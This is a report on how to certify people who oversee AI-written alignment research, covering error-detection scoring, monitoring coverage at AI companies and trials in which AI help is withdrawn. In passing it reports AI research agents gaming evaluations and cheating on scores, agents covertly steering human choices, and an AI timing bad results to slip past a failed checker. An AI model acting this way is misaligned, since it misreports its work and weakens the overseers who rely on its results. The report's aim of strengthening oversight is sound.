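# Certifying that a rapidly trained alignment overseer has independent judgment

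## The overseer's job and what certification would have to show

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and how to tell whether they do. An alignment overseer is a person who judges whether alignment research produced by AI systems is sound enough to act on. AI companies already have people who review some of what their systems do, and several plans for making very capable AI safe would give human judges a larger role. No certificate exists for this work, and no study has tested one. This section covers what a certificate would have to establish about an overseer, especially one who trained quickly and was taught by an AI system.

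### Research by machines, judged by people

Much alignment research starts from a known fault, such as a model deferring to whatever its user believes (sycophancy) or stating something false under pressure. A researcher proposes a change to the training, trains a model with it, and measures whether the fault shrinks. The researcher then checks that the improvement holds outside the original test and that the change has not damaged other abilities. Other alignment research deals with less clearly defined questions, such as whether good behaviour under test is evidence of good behaviour when a model has the chance to do real harm.

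AI systems now do part of this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. By August 2026, Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI completed most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved.

Several safety plans depend on extending the practice to alignment. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* calls this "alignment bootstrapping" and finds it in the plans of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and in independent plans by three safety researchers. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, outlines how it might work. Copies of the current AI agent work with human researchers to align the next one. Together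 they produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not covertly pursuing an objective of its own. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the next agent, which then helps align its successor. At first people choose the research directions and assemble the assessment. Later the agents do much of that too, and people evaluate the agents' work, as a funding body would review the results of a grant.

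Specialists who can do this evaluation are few and slow compared with the machines, so some versions of the plan assume that newcomers can learn the job rapidly with AI help. There is no agreed definition of "rapidly", and the closest published standard is for experience rather than training. In 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner recruited 28 "experienced" researchers for *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They required at least one year of technical AI safety work and a paper on a relevant fault, and their recruits averaged 2.5 years. A course of weeks or a few months is rapid by comparison. One reason to doubt that it would be enough comes from the philosopher Carlsmith, who argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that it would probably be hard, even with AI assistance, to get average online crowdworkers to evaluate new research in string theory.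 He is describing help at the moment of judging, and a training course might do better or worse, but the novices would start out knowing just as little about the material.

### What there is to judge

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), from April, is a fair sample of the work. The researchers gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small, weak model teaches a larger one and the larger one should end up better than its teacher. The weak model stands in for people, the strong one for future AI that outstrips them. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

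(strong model's result after weak teaching − weak model's result) ÷ (strong model's best possible result − weak model's result)

A score of 0 means the strong model only matched its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it could have if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days refining four existing methods and reached 0.23. The nine copies reached 0.97 after five more days, which took 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000.

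A result that close to 1 could persuade a company to use a method that doesn't work as well elsewhere. When the researchers tried this one on new kinds of task, it scored 0.94 in mathematics but only 0.47 in coding, and it gave no statistically significant gain on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. Some agents had also gamed the set-up. In mathematics, one bypassed the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick the most common answer, since that was usually right. On a coding task, an agent ran the code against some tests to get the result it was supposed to predict. Anthropic caught these entries and disqualified them. An overseer would have to do the same, and would also have to notice the less obvious problem that a legitimate method may work only for the models and data it was developed on.

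Chen and colleagues applied the approach to ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Their agents proposed 1,601 methods, far too many for anyone to check by rerunning them. Even reading about them, at an hour each, would take one person about forty working weeks. So each agent wrote a short paper on its method before any results came in, and AI monitors compared the paper with the code. A later AI check confirmed 39 cases of cheating, 26 of which amounted to rerunning the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. The best AI methods beat the 28 human researchers' best ideas on all seven faults the researchers worked on. An overseer who saw only that comparison would have to think of two limits that Chen and colleagues point out: the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the AI figure is the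 best of roughly 150 noisy attempts.

Their test for lost abilities is a harder case. A method failed only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet all ten passed. With 200 test prompts, the intervals were so wide that a method could pass with a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues write in an appendix that the test rules out a collapse but does not certify that ability is unchanged. In their summary, they write that the methods largely preserve general capability. An overseer would have to decide questions such as whether a developer could rely on the summary's claim, given the caveat in the appendix. Another version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized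 Alignment Failures* (2026).

### Fuzzy tasks and the errors they hide

Both experiments had a score, which much alignment research lacks. Bowkis and colleagues, following the alignment researcher Jan Leike, call a task crisp if anyone competent can verify success, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if it has no clear standard of success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy. For example, few people could define what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but nearly everyone can recognize one. Oversight is harder on fuzzy tasks where human judgment is unreliable, because a reviewer's approval is then weak evidence that the work is right.

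Two of these are central to any safety assessment. The first is deciding what a stand-in test implies about real situations, since nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster and watch what happens. The second is combining evidence. Suppose ten papers each offer some reason to think the next agent is safe, and all ten assume the same theory of how models behave. A reader who treats them as ten separate reasons will conclude that the risk is small. But if the theory is wrong, all ten fail together, and the reader's conclusion may be badly wrong even if no paper contains any other mistake. Later work exposes such errors in most sciences, but in alignment they may come to light only after a dangerous system has been released.

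Research by people has these troubles as well. Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons why errors in AI-generated research may be harder to spot. Developers train AI on human approval, which weeds out the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI also makes mistakes that people would not make: an agent might call a file "scheming_test.py" and so tip off the very model under test, and a reviewer used to human colleagues would hardly think to check. Then there are arguments that may rest on concepts no human can follow. Finally, agents that share weights, training data and training methods tend to go wrong together, so agreement among ten of them is worth less than agreement among ten laboratories. (The body of the paper adds a fifth reason, sheer volume, which also pushes reviewers to hurry.)

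The paper argues this but doesn't measure it. It cites many AI errors without comparing how often reviewers miss AI mistakes and human ones, and it acknowledges that many AI errors are still fairly easy to catch. The argument still matters for the design of any certificate. If AI errors differ in kind from human ones, a candidate who finds the flaws in old human-written papers has practised on the wrong errors. And if some arguments are too hard for anyone to evaluate, no exam can qualify a person to approve them.

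### How much people check now

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects what the companies have disclosed. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, the weekly total must be between 50 and 100 million, of which people read 0.0001% or less. These figures cover only the company's most-used internal platform. The report's estimate for OpenAI is 0.001% to 0.01%. According to IT Brief UK, the raw counts were tens of millions of coding sessions in five months and about 1,000 alerts that went to human reviewers, many of them set off by OpenAI's own deliberate tests.

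These reviewers look for misbehaviour, which is a different job from judging whether a research result holds up, and the figures don't show how much AI-written research humans read carefully. At 50 transcripts a week, the reviewers would need about two years to get through an incident that raised 5,000 flags, although Pistillo and colleagues allow that they might work faster in an emergency.

Less is known about how good the human reviewers are. Apollo has put bad behaviour into real transcripts to see what AI monitors at both companies miss. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test like this for the human reviewers, and they propose planting errors to test them. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not evaluate its human review step extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

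*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, names five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. The two that matter most here are people's limited attention and the limits their expertise places on what they can verify. Adding reviewers would ease the shortage of attention, but it would help with expertise only if the new reviewers could judge the work, and a company that trains people fast has a strong incentive to assume that they can.

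### Three parts of independent judgment

What a certificate would have to show is independent judgment, and the word "independent" covers three separate things.

Judgment is unaided when the person works without the AI tool or any equivalent one. The examiner has to say what else is allowed, since working with the paper's code and a statistics package is a different task from working with a pencil. The AI is taken away because a person can sign a decision without having made it. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, each person's AI agent had a covert assignment to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues do not report how often people would have chosen it without the agent, so the figure cannot show how much the agents influenced them, but it is enough to make a signature poor evidence of judgment.

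Judgment must also be free of inherited errors, meaning mistakes that a person learned from an AI and repeats when the AI is gone. For example, an AI tutor might teach a trainee that two results with overlapping confidence intervals do not really differ. She then takes an exam with no AI in the room, where she reviews a paper in which a new training method cut a model's score for following instructions from 61% to 50% on 200 prompts. She calculates the intervals correctly, sees that they overlap, and judges the method harmless. The rule her tutor taught her is wrong, because if the method had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in forty tries.

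The last requirement is that the person be wrong on different cases from the AI. Say an AI reviewer misses 10 of every 100 flawed papers and a human reviewer misses 20. The share that slips past both is

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(person misses, given that the AI misses)

If the two sets of misses are unrelated, the last term is 0.2 and 2 papers in 100 get through. If the person also misses every paper that the AI misses, the last term is 1 and 10 get through, as many as with no human reviewer. The person scores 80% in both cases, so an examiner who looked only at that score could not tell whether the person catches anything the AI misses.

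Inheriting the AI's errors would produce this overlap, but learning from the same literature might too. When Chen and colleagues' agents worked on sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed a single earlier paper's approach. A person who learned the field from the same papers could have the AI's blind spots without ever having used the AI.

Three kinds of test could supply evidence of independent judgment. In a withheld-assistance exam, candidates who trained with AI help work on new material without it. A planted-error check puts a known flaw into otherwise checked work and records whether the candidate finds it. A calibration check compares how confident candidates say they are with how often they are right.

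All three need an answer key that does not come from the AI that did the teaching. Otherwise, the trainee with the bad rule about intervals would get full marks. For research on fuzzy tasks, Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of known answers: problems that specialists find easy to judge but outsiders do not, and finished research projects too recent to be in the AI's training data. Examiners could use both. But these sources cover only questions that someone has already answered, and an overseer's most important decisions will often concern open questions, including some on which safety researchers disagree.

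## Measurement theory: how to score the detection of errors

An examiner with a good answer key still has to turn a candidate's verdicts into a score. The score should combine the detection rate, which is the share of flawed papers that the candidate flags, with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound papers that the candidate wrongly flags. The detection rate is not enough by itself, because a candidate who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, provides a way to combine the two rates. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using it to judge how well people oversee AI.

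### Why the detection rate is not enough

Some researchers report detection rates without false-alarm rates. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had a set of AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors and made 512 comments, while the worst caught 30 and made 125. Litvak acknowledges not measuring how many comments were mistaken. Without that figure, we can't tell how much of the best system's lead comes from judgment and how much from objecting more often.

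False alarms can also rise while detection stays almost perfect. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) asked five AI models to check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Each recommendation was either right or broke exactly one of the user's conditions, and the models were always given the review that exposed the fault. The study then added increasingly detailed accounts of how each recommendation had supposedly been checked. When the reviews weren't labelled with the restaurant they described, the models rejected 99% to 100% of the faulty recommendations, however detailed the account. But false alarms on correct recommendations rose from 39% to 60%, and in one model from 58% to 96%. A test that scored only detection would have given that model a nearly perfect score, although it was rejecting almost every recommendation.

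A certificate should calculate its false-positive rate per paper, not per comment, because an overseer decides whether a whole piece of work is fit to act on. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) defines the rate as the share of a reviewer's comments on clean papers that a panel judged clearly false. On astrophysics papers, this was below 9% for all but two systems. But a reviewer who makes twenty comments on every clean paper, one of them false, has a rate of only 5% by that definition and still gets something wrong about every paper.

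### From two rates to one number

Suppose each paper arouses some degree of suspicion in a reviewer. Flawed papers arouse more on average, but a sound paper that is clumsily written can look worse than a polished flawed one. The reviewer flags every paper that arouses more suspicion than some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. To detect more flawed papers with fewer false alarms, the reviewer has to get better at telling flawed papers from sound ones.

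The sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures that ability separately from the threshold. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the standard version. It assumes that suspicion follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve for sound papers and another, with the same spread, for flawed papers. On a scale of standard deviations, the average sound paper is at 0, the average flawed paper is at d′, and the threshold is at t.

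The derivation uses a function, z(p), which gives the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the curve's center at 0, so z(0.5) = 0. Similarly, z(0.75) = 0.67, z(0.90) = 1.28 and z(0.20) = −0.84.

The false-alarm rate is the share of the sound-paper curve above t. Because the curve is symmetrical, that equals the share below −t. The flawed-paper curve is the same shape moved up by d′, so

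z(false-alarm rate) = −t

z(detection rate) = d′ − t

Subtracting the first line from the second removes the threshold:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A reviewer who only guesses gets a score of 0, whatever share of papers they reject. If a reviewer rejects everything, both rates are 100% and both z values are infinite, but researchers conventionally score this as 0 too.

Now take an exam with 40 flawed papers and 40 sound ones. A candidate flags 30 of the flawed papers and 8 of the sound ones, for a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Then

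d′ = z(0.75) − z(0.20) = 0.674 + 0.842 = 1.516, or about 1.52

Someone with the same d′ who flagged only 5% of sound papers would catch 45% of the flawed ones, and someone who flagged 40% of sound papers would catch 90%. All three are equally good at telling flawed work from sound work, but an examiner who ranked them by detection rate would place them far apart.

The threshold still matters, partly because AI advice can move it without changing d′, so a certificate should report both rates next to d′. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people word puzzles in which they had to decide whether a theme was present. Participants who saw AI recommendations, which were right 70% of the time, accepted themes on less evidence than those working without AI, but d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′,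 but their knowledge made no difference to where they set the threshold. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, but their participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, which is weak support for a claim about experts.

d′ assumes that suspicion is equally spread among flawed and sound papers, an assumption Stanislaw and Todorov call "particularly suspect". It could easily fail in research, since some flaws are glaring and others nearly invisible, whereas sound papers may differ less. Suppose suspicion varies one and a half times as much among flawed papers as among sound ones, and the two averages are 2 units apart. A reviewer who wrongly flags 20% of sound papers would then have a d′ of 1.61. If the same reviewer became stricter about what to flag and wrongly flagged only 5%, d′ would be 1.88. An examiner who collects only yes-or-no verdicts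 can't detect this problem. If candidates instead rate each paper on a scale, such as from 1 (certainly sound) to 6 (certainly flawed), the examiner can treat each point on the scale as a possible threshold, calculate five pairs of rates and test whether the spreads match. The same ratings also give a measure of ability that doesn't need the assumption.

### How much one exam can settle

With 80 papers, luck has a lot of room. A formula in *How to test for phasic modulation of neural and behavioural responses*, a methods paper from neuroscience, gives the standard error of d′, which is the typical size of the error due to chance. With H for the detection rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

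(standard error)² = H(1 − H) ÷ [flawed papers × h(H)²] + F(1 − F) ÷ [sound papers × h(F)²]

where h is the height of the bell curve at the z value for that rate. For the candidate above, the two terms are 0.046 and 0.051, and the square root of their sum is 0.31. The 95% interval is therefore 1.52 ± 0.61, or about 0.90 to 2.13. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, a person at the bottom of that range would catch about half of all flawed papers and a person at the top would catch 90%.

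That is precise enough to fail a weak candidate but not to rank two middling ones, whose scores would have to differ by almost 0.9 before an examiner could attribute the difference to ability. Halving the standard error takes four times as many papers, which at an hour per paper would lengthen the exam from two working weeks to eight.

Shorter exams are less precise than they appear. Schwarz (2021), in *The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance*, works through a test with 14 cases of each kind. An observer with 10 detections and 4 false alarms gets a d′ of 1.13 with a standard error of 0.50, giving a 95% interval from 0.15 to above 2. If the same observer says "yes" more freely and gets 13 detections and 9 false alarms, d′ hardly changes, but the standard error grows to 0.61 and the interval includes zero. An examiner would conclude that the observer does better than chance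 from the first result but not from the second. Schwarz adds that the formula itself becomes unreliable for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%.

Perfect scores raise a related difficulty, because z of 100% is infinite. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a common remedy, which is to add half a case to the number of detections and to the number of false alarms, and one case to each total. A faultless candidate then scores 4.5 on an exam with 40 papers of each kind and 3.4 on an exam with ten. Only the length of the exam differs, so a pass mark in d′ means little unless the certifying body also fixes the number of papers.

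### What a flag is worth when flaws are rare

Half the papers in the exam were flawed. The share of papers that are flawed, called the base rate, could be very different at work, and it affects how likely a verdict is to be correct. Suppose the exam candidate reviews 10,000 papers, of which 1% are flawed. The candidate flags 75 of the 100 flawed papers and, with a false-alarm rate of 20%, 1,980 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only 75 of the 2,055 flagged papers, or 3.6%, are flawed, compared with 30 of 38, or 79%, in the exam.

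To catch 75% of flaws at that base rate with about half of its alarms correct, the candidate would need a false-alarm rate of 0.76% and a d′ of about 3.1, twice the exam score. This calculation is probably too optimistic, because people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare.

Nobody knows the base rate of errors in AI-produced alignment research. The limited evidence on AI research in general suggests a rate well above 1%. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites one evaluation that found wrong or invented numbers in four of seven AI-written manuscripts. In another, AI systems failed or produced flawed output in 34.2% of 231 runs. Neither figure is an estimate of what an overseer would meet, because the first comes from very few manuscripts and the second from a test designed to challenge the systems' research integrity. But they justify also doing the calculation at a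 higher rate. Each row below has the same d′ of 1.52.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | If 1% of papers are flawed: flags that are right | If 1% are flawed: approved papers with a flaw | If 34% are flawed: flags that are right | If 34% are flawed: approved papers with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 5% | 8% | 0.6% | 82% | 23% |
| 75% | 20% | 4% | 0.3% | 66% | 14% |
| 90% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% | 54% | 8% |

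When flaws are rare, the main problem is wasted effort, because the overseer's colleagues chase false alarms and may stop taking flags seriously. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, radiologists with a similar problem learned to screen all their images with a lenient threshold and then re-examine the suspicious ones with a strict one. Overseers could do the same wherever a second look takes little effort.

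When flaws are common, the main danger is approving flawed papers. With the exam candidate's rates and a base rate of 34%, one approved paper in seven is flawed. A company that acts on approved research when it releases a new model most needs to know this proportion, which can't be calculated from exam scores without an estimate of the base rate.

### Testing the same people with and without the checker

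*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) turns these measures into a plan for testing staff at a hypothetical organisation. The staff review work with the help of an automated checker, and the plan tests whether they could still find errors if the checker failed. One suggested use is in reviewing AI-produced research.

The organisation first names the class of error that matters and says what evidence reviewers would still have without the checker. It then tests the same people with and without the checker on new cases whose answers independent judges have already settled. If natural errors are too rare, it plants some. For AI research, Gan and Gan suggest planting leakage of test data into the training data, an unsuitable statistical test, or a sign error.

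The results go into a simple equation. If the person and the checker bring independent evidence, the squares of their d′ scores add up:

(d′ with the checker)² = (d′ without the checker)² + (the checker's own d′)²

Gan and Gan illustrate this with imaginary staff who catch 50.0% of errors unaided and 91.1% with the checker, at a false-alarm rate of 5% both times. Their d′ is 1.645 unaided and 2.993 aided. The squares are 2.71 and 8.96, so the checker adds 6.25. A checker working alone with a d′ of 2.5 also has a square of 6.25, so the staff make full use of it. If real staff gained less, either their evidence would overlap with the checker's or they would be using the checker badly, for instance by deferring to it. The equation can't show which explanation is right. To find out whether a person is wrong on different cases from the AI, an examiner would also have to compare which papers each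 missed.

The same method converts a safety target into a pass mark. To detect 90% of errors with 5% false alarms, a person needs a d′ of 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.93. MRC CBU's *Magnitudes of dprimes for true positives and false positive rates*, a reference table from a Cambridge research unit, gives the same figure and marks anything over 2 as atypical. The hypothetical staff have a squared d′ of 2.71 and need 8.56. If the organisation accepted 20% false alarms, detecting 90% of errors would require a d′ of only 2.12.

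Gan and Gan calculate that 100 flawed and 100 clean cases would measure the staff's d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. Adding 300 more clean cases would cut it to 0.16, because a false-alarm rate as low as 5% contributes more of the error than the detection rate does. Examiners would therefore gain more precision by adding sound papers than by devising clever errors. The 200-case test is large enough to show that these staff are far below the 90% target, but much too small to show their skill declining from one period to the next. In the simulation described below, the staff would lose 0.37 from their squared score in one period without practice or training. An examiner would need roughly 35 times as many cases to have an even chance of detecting a drop that small. Gan and Gan recommend longer gaps between tests, or pooling results across people.

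### Better checkers and weaker reviewers

The paper's most striking numbers come from a simulation whose parameters Gan and Gan describe as "illustrative, not estimated". Staff lose 15% of their skill each period (the paper gives no length for a period) unless practice or training replaces it. Both cost money, and the organisation buys the amounts that minimise its total costs, including all the harm from errors that get through. The checker is out of action 20% of the time, usually in long stretches. Gan and Gan compare three versions of the checker, each after a long period of operation, with false alarms fixed at 5%.

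| Checker's own d′ | Routine work kept for practice | Staff's unaided d′ | Detection while the checker works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100% | 2.32 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| 2.5 | 31% | 1.65 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| 4.0 | 0% | 0.85 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the organisation catches 99.3% of errors until the checker fails, and 21.5% afterwards. People without specialist training would catch 12.6%.

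This happens because extra evidence improves detection less when there is already plenty. For staff at the low skill level in the bottom row, adding one unit to squared d′ raises detection by about 10 percentage points when the weakest checker is running, but by only 0.2 points when the strongest is. While the strongest checker works, there is therefore little reason to pay for the training. The organisation in the model foresees the loss of skill and accepts it. Over the long run it misses fewer errors with the best checker than with the worst (8.8% against 15.0%), but when the checker fails it misses more (41.3% against 23.0%).

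The organisation could limit the damage by requiring that staff always be able to catch at least half of all errors unaided. In the simulation, this adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15% with the strongest. The organisation could also tolerate more false alarms during a failure. Raising the allowed false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases worst-case detection from 21.5% to 50.6%.

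Training people after the checker has failed doesn't help with the first decisions. Gan and Gan show this with separate arithmetic that doesn't depend on the simulation. Suppose the job requires a skill level of 1, people keep 90% of their skill from one period to the next, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. Someone who starts at exactly 1 drops to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729 before help arrives. To be still at 1 for the fourth decision, they have to start at

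1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372

The 10% loss and the four-period delay are hypothetical, like the numbers in the simulation, but the arithmetic implies that a certificate's pass mark has to be higher than the job requires. If skill faded at that rate, and the job required catching 90% of errors with a 5% false-alarm rate, a candidate would have to catch about 96% on the day of the exam. The margin could be smaller if reviewing during the failure kept people in practice, or if some trainees were already close to finishing.

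### Where the model could be wrong

The rule that squared d′ values add is the easiest assumption to check, and people usually perform worse than it predicts. In *Leaving money on the table*, 127 people did a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid. Their aided performance was always worse than the best possible combination, and the gap was largest when the aid was most reliable. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, McCarley (2020) gave people an aid with a d′ of 3 and found that they combined its advice with their own judgment much less efficiently than pairs of people combine theirs. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues reanalysed five experiments in which people compared faces with the help of recognition software. The people consistently did worse than the software alone.

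If reviewers of research behave the same way, detection with the best checker would be below 99.3%, and skilled staff would be worth more than the simulation implies. That ought to make the loss of skill smaller. But an organisation that noticed its software doing better alone might stop asking people altogether, and they would get no practice. An examiner can't work out a person's unaided ability by subtracting the checker's share from an aided score, so the person has to sit the test without the checker.

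A second assumption is that people add something while the checker is working. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose workers are less productive than its AI, so their skill is valuable to the firm mainly as a fallback. In that case, as Gan and Gan acknowledge, a better checker doesn't by itself make skill less valuable. The AI's failure rate matters more, though its effect isn't simple. A more reliable AI needs a fallback less often, but workers in this model learn best from a system that mostly works and sometimes doesn't. Singh and colleagues also find that when workers can change jobs, a more capable AI can lead firms to invest more in skill, since good workers prefer employers who help them improve.

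Which model fits alignment depends on the overseer's role. A certificate is meant to identify overseers who catch errors that the AI misses. Such overseers add evidence while the AI works, as in Gan and Gan's model, so the incentive to let skill lapse would apply to the people most worth certifying.

The result also depends on how many false alarms an organisation will accept. It holds for any checker if the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3%. Below that rate, a weak checker and a skilled person can make each other more valuable, although the result still holds if the checker can find at least half of the errors without specialist help. An overseer looking for rare flaws would need a false-alarm rate below 1%, so this stricter case would apply to it.

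Gan and Gan also assume that errors arrive at a steady rate and that everyone knows when the checker has failed. An AI system trying to get a bad result approved could wait for a failure. In the simulation, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors on average, but 78.5% at the start of a failure that follows a long working spell. A minimum standard for unaided detection would protect against bad timing, but not against kinds of error that nobody had thought to test.

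Like every score in this family, d′ describes a person's performance only on a particular set of flaws. *SoundnessBench* (2026) shows that an easy set can mislead. GPT-5.4 approved 77% of 100 sound research proposals, but only 1% after methodological flaws were inserted into them. If this were an exam, the model would have a detection rate of 99%, a false-alarm rate of 23% and a d′ of about 3.1, above the pass mark of 2.93. Yet the same model was too lenient with proposals whose flaws were natural and less obvious.

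An experiment could test whether good checkers wear down human skill. Some evidence from colonoscopy and aviation suggests that unaided performance gets worse under routine automation, but Gan and Gan accept that it doesn't isolate the cause. They propose introducing a checker to different teams in random order, recording how much practice and training each team gets, and testing everyone unaided at intervals. Some teams, also chosen at random, would receive extra training to replace the lost practice. If unaided scores held steady as practice fell, skill would be more durable than the model assumes. If cheap training kept the scores up, an organisation could rely on the checker and keep capable reviewers too.

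## Experiments that withdraw AI help after training

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes a way to test how well people can fact-check without an AI tool after they have practised with it. People practise judging whether online claims are true, some of them with AI help, and a week or two later they judge new claims without it. A withheld-assistance exam for overseers would follow the same steps, with research papers in place of claims. Trattner's two measures also help interpret existing trials, some of which seem to contradict each other.

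### Two measures and a choice of comparison

Trattner's "Epistemic Transfer Effect" measures what earlier practice with the AI did for later unaided work:

transfer effect = later unaided score after practice with AI − later unaided score after some other activity

The "Tool-Removal Cost" measures how much the tool helps while people have it:

tool gain = score with the tool − score without it, both soon after practice

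Trattner concedes that "cost" is a misleading word here. Someone who scores 90% with a tool and 70% without it may have scored 60% before using it, in which case they have lost nothing.

In Trattner's hypothetical example, people average 70% on the later test if they practised with AI, 70% if they practised the same task without it, and 60% if they didn't practise. The tool gain is 20 points. The transfer effect is 10 points compared with no practice, so the AI seems to teach well, but it is zero compared with ordinary practice. Trattner calls this "verification on loan", because people do better with the tool but keep no extra skill once it is taken away. If ordinary practice had led to a score of 80%, practising with AI would have meant a loss of 10 points by comparison.

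Both measures are averages over groups, since nobody can go through the same training once with AI and once without. A certifying body can use them to check whether its course works, but whether a candidate is good enough depends on that candidate's own score. If the job requires 80%, someone who scores 70% should fail, however the AI compares with other teachers.

The tool gain is easy to measure badly. Trattner describes a study of 552 American adults in which people in one AI group practised on ten health claims, then judged 89% of new claims correctly with the AI and 69% without it. But they all had the AI for the first four of these new claims and not for the last four, so tiredness could account for some of the gap. Trattner therefore doesn't treat the 19-point difference as a tool gain.

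### Trials in which people did worse without the AI

Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students in Turkey an AI assistant for mathematics practice. Some used a largely unrestricted version of GPT-4, and others used a tutor that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study included about 1,000 students, and that unrestricted GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on an exam without AI by 17%. The tutor removed most of the loss. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cautions that this doesn't mean students learned more with the tutor than they would have without AI.

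Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found losses after much shorter exposure. They ran three online experiments with a total of 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, and some of the people had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others, and skipped more of them (20% against 11%).

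Some of that gap came from how the study excluded people. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could pass by asking it for the answers. That rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, which left more weak students in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a test before anyone had AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Pay didn't depend on correct answers in either experiment, so some people may have stopped trying. A candidate whose job depends on an exam would have more reason to persist.

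*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the trial closest to an overseer's work. The trial gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others, with the largest gap on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

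Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them. If so, an overseer who trained on clean, AI-written analyses would miss the practice that matters most for finding faults. The effect was 0.74 standard deviations, but with so few people the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.3. The quiz also came right after the tasks, so it doesn't show whether the gap would have lasted.

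### Assisted scores as a guide to unaided ability

Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, found that doing better with AI did not mean doing better without it, which is a reason for an examiner to keep the unaided exam. In their October study, 111 people finished a game of Othello with help from a chat assistant and then played two similar endgames alone. Another 100 people played all three alone. In the first game, people with the assistant finished with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, and those without it averaged 21.5. In the later games, people who had used the assistant were ahead by only 0.25 discs (95% interval −0.58 to 1.09). This is close to Trattner's "on loan" pattern, since the AI helped while people had it and made little difference afterwards.

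Among the 97 assisted players who finished every game, those who did better with the assistant tended to do worse alone. The correlation was −0.31, where 0 means no relation and −1 means the two rankings are exact opposites. Li and colleagues also sorted these players by whether they did well or badly in each part. Of the 29 who did well with the assistant, 11 (38%) did well alone, compared with 45 (66%) of the 68 who did badly with it. An examiner who picked people by their assisted results would therefore have chosen the group less likely to do well alone.

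The likely reason is that asking for the next move helped people win but taught them little. One player sent only requests for moves, four of them just the word "now?", and won with 33 discs with the assistant but averaged 24 alone. Another asked about general principles, such as whether to prefer edge squares, and never asked for a move. That player lost badly with the assistant (19 discs) but tied for the best unaided score, 36. Players who more often explained their own thinking did better alone, although they might have paid closer attention anyway.

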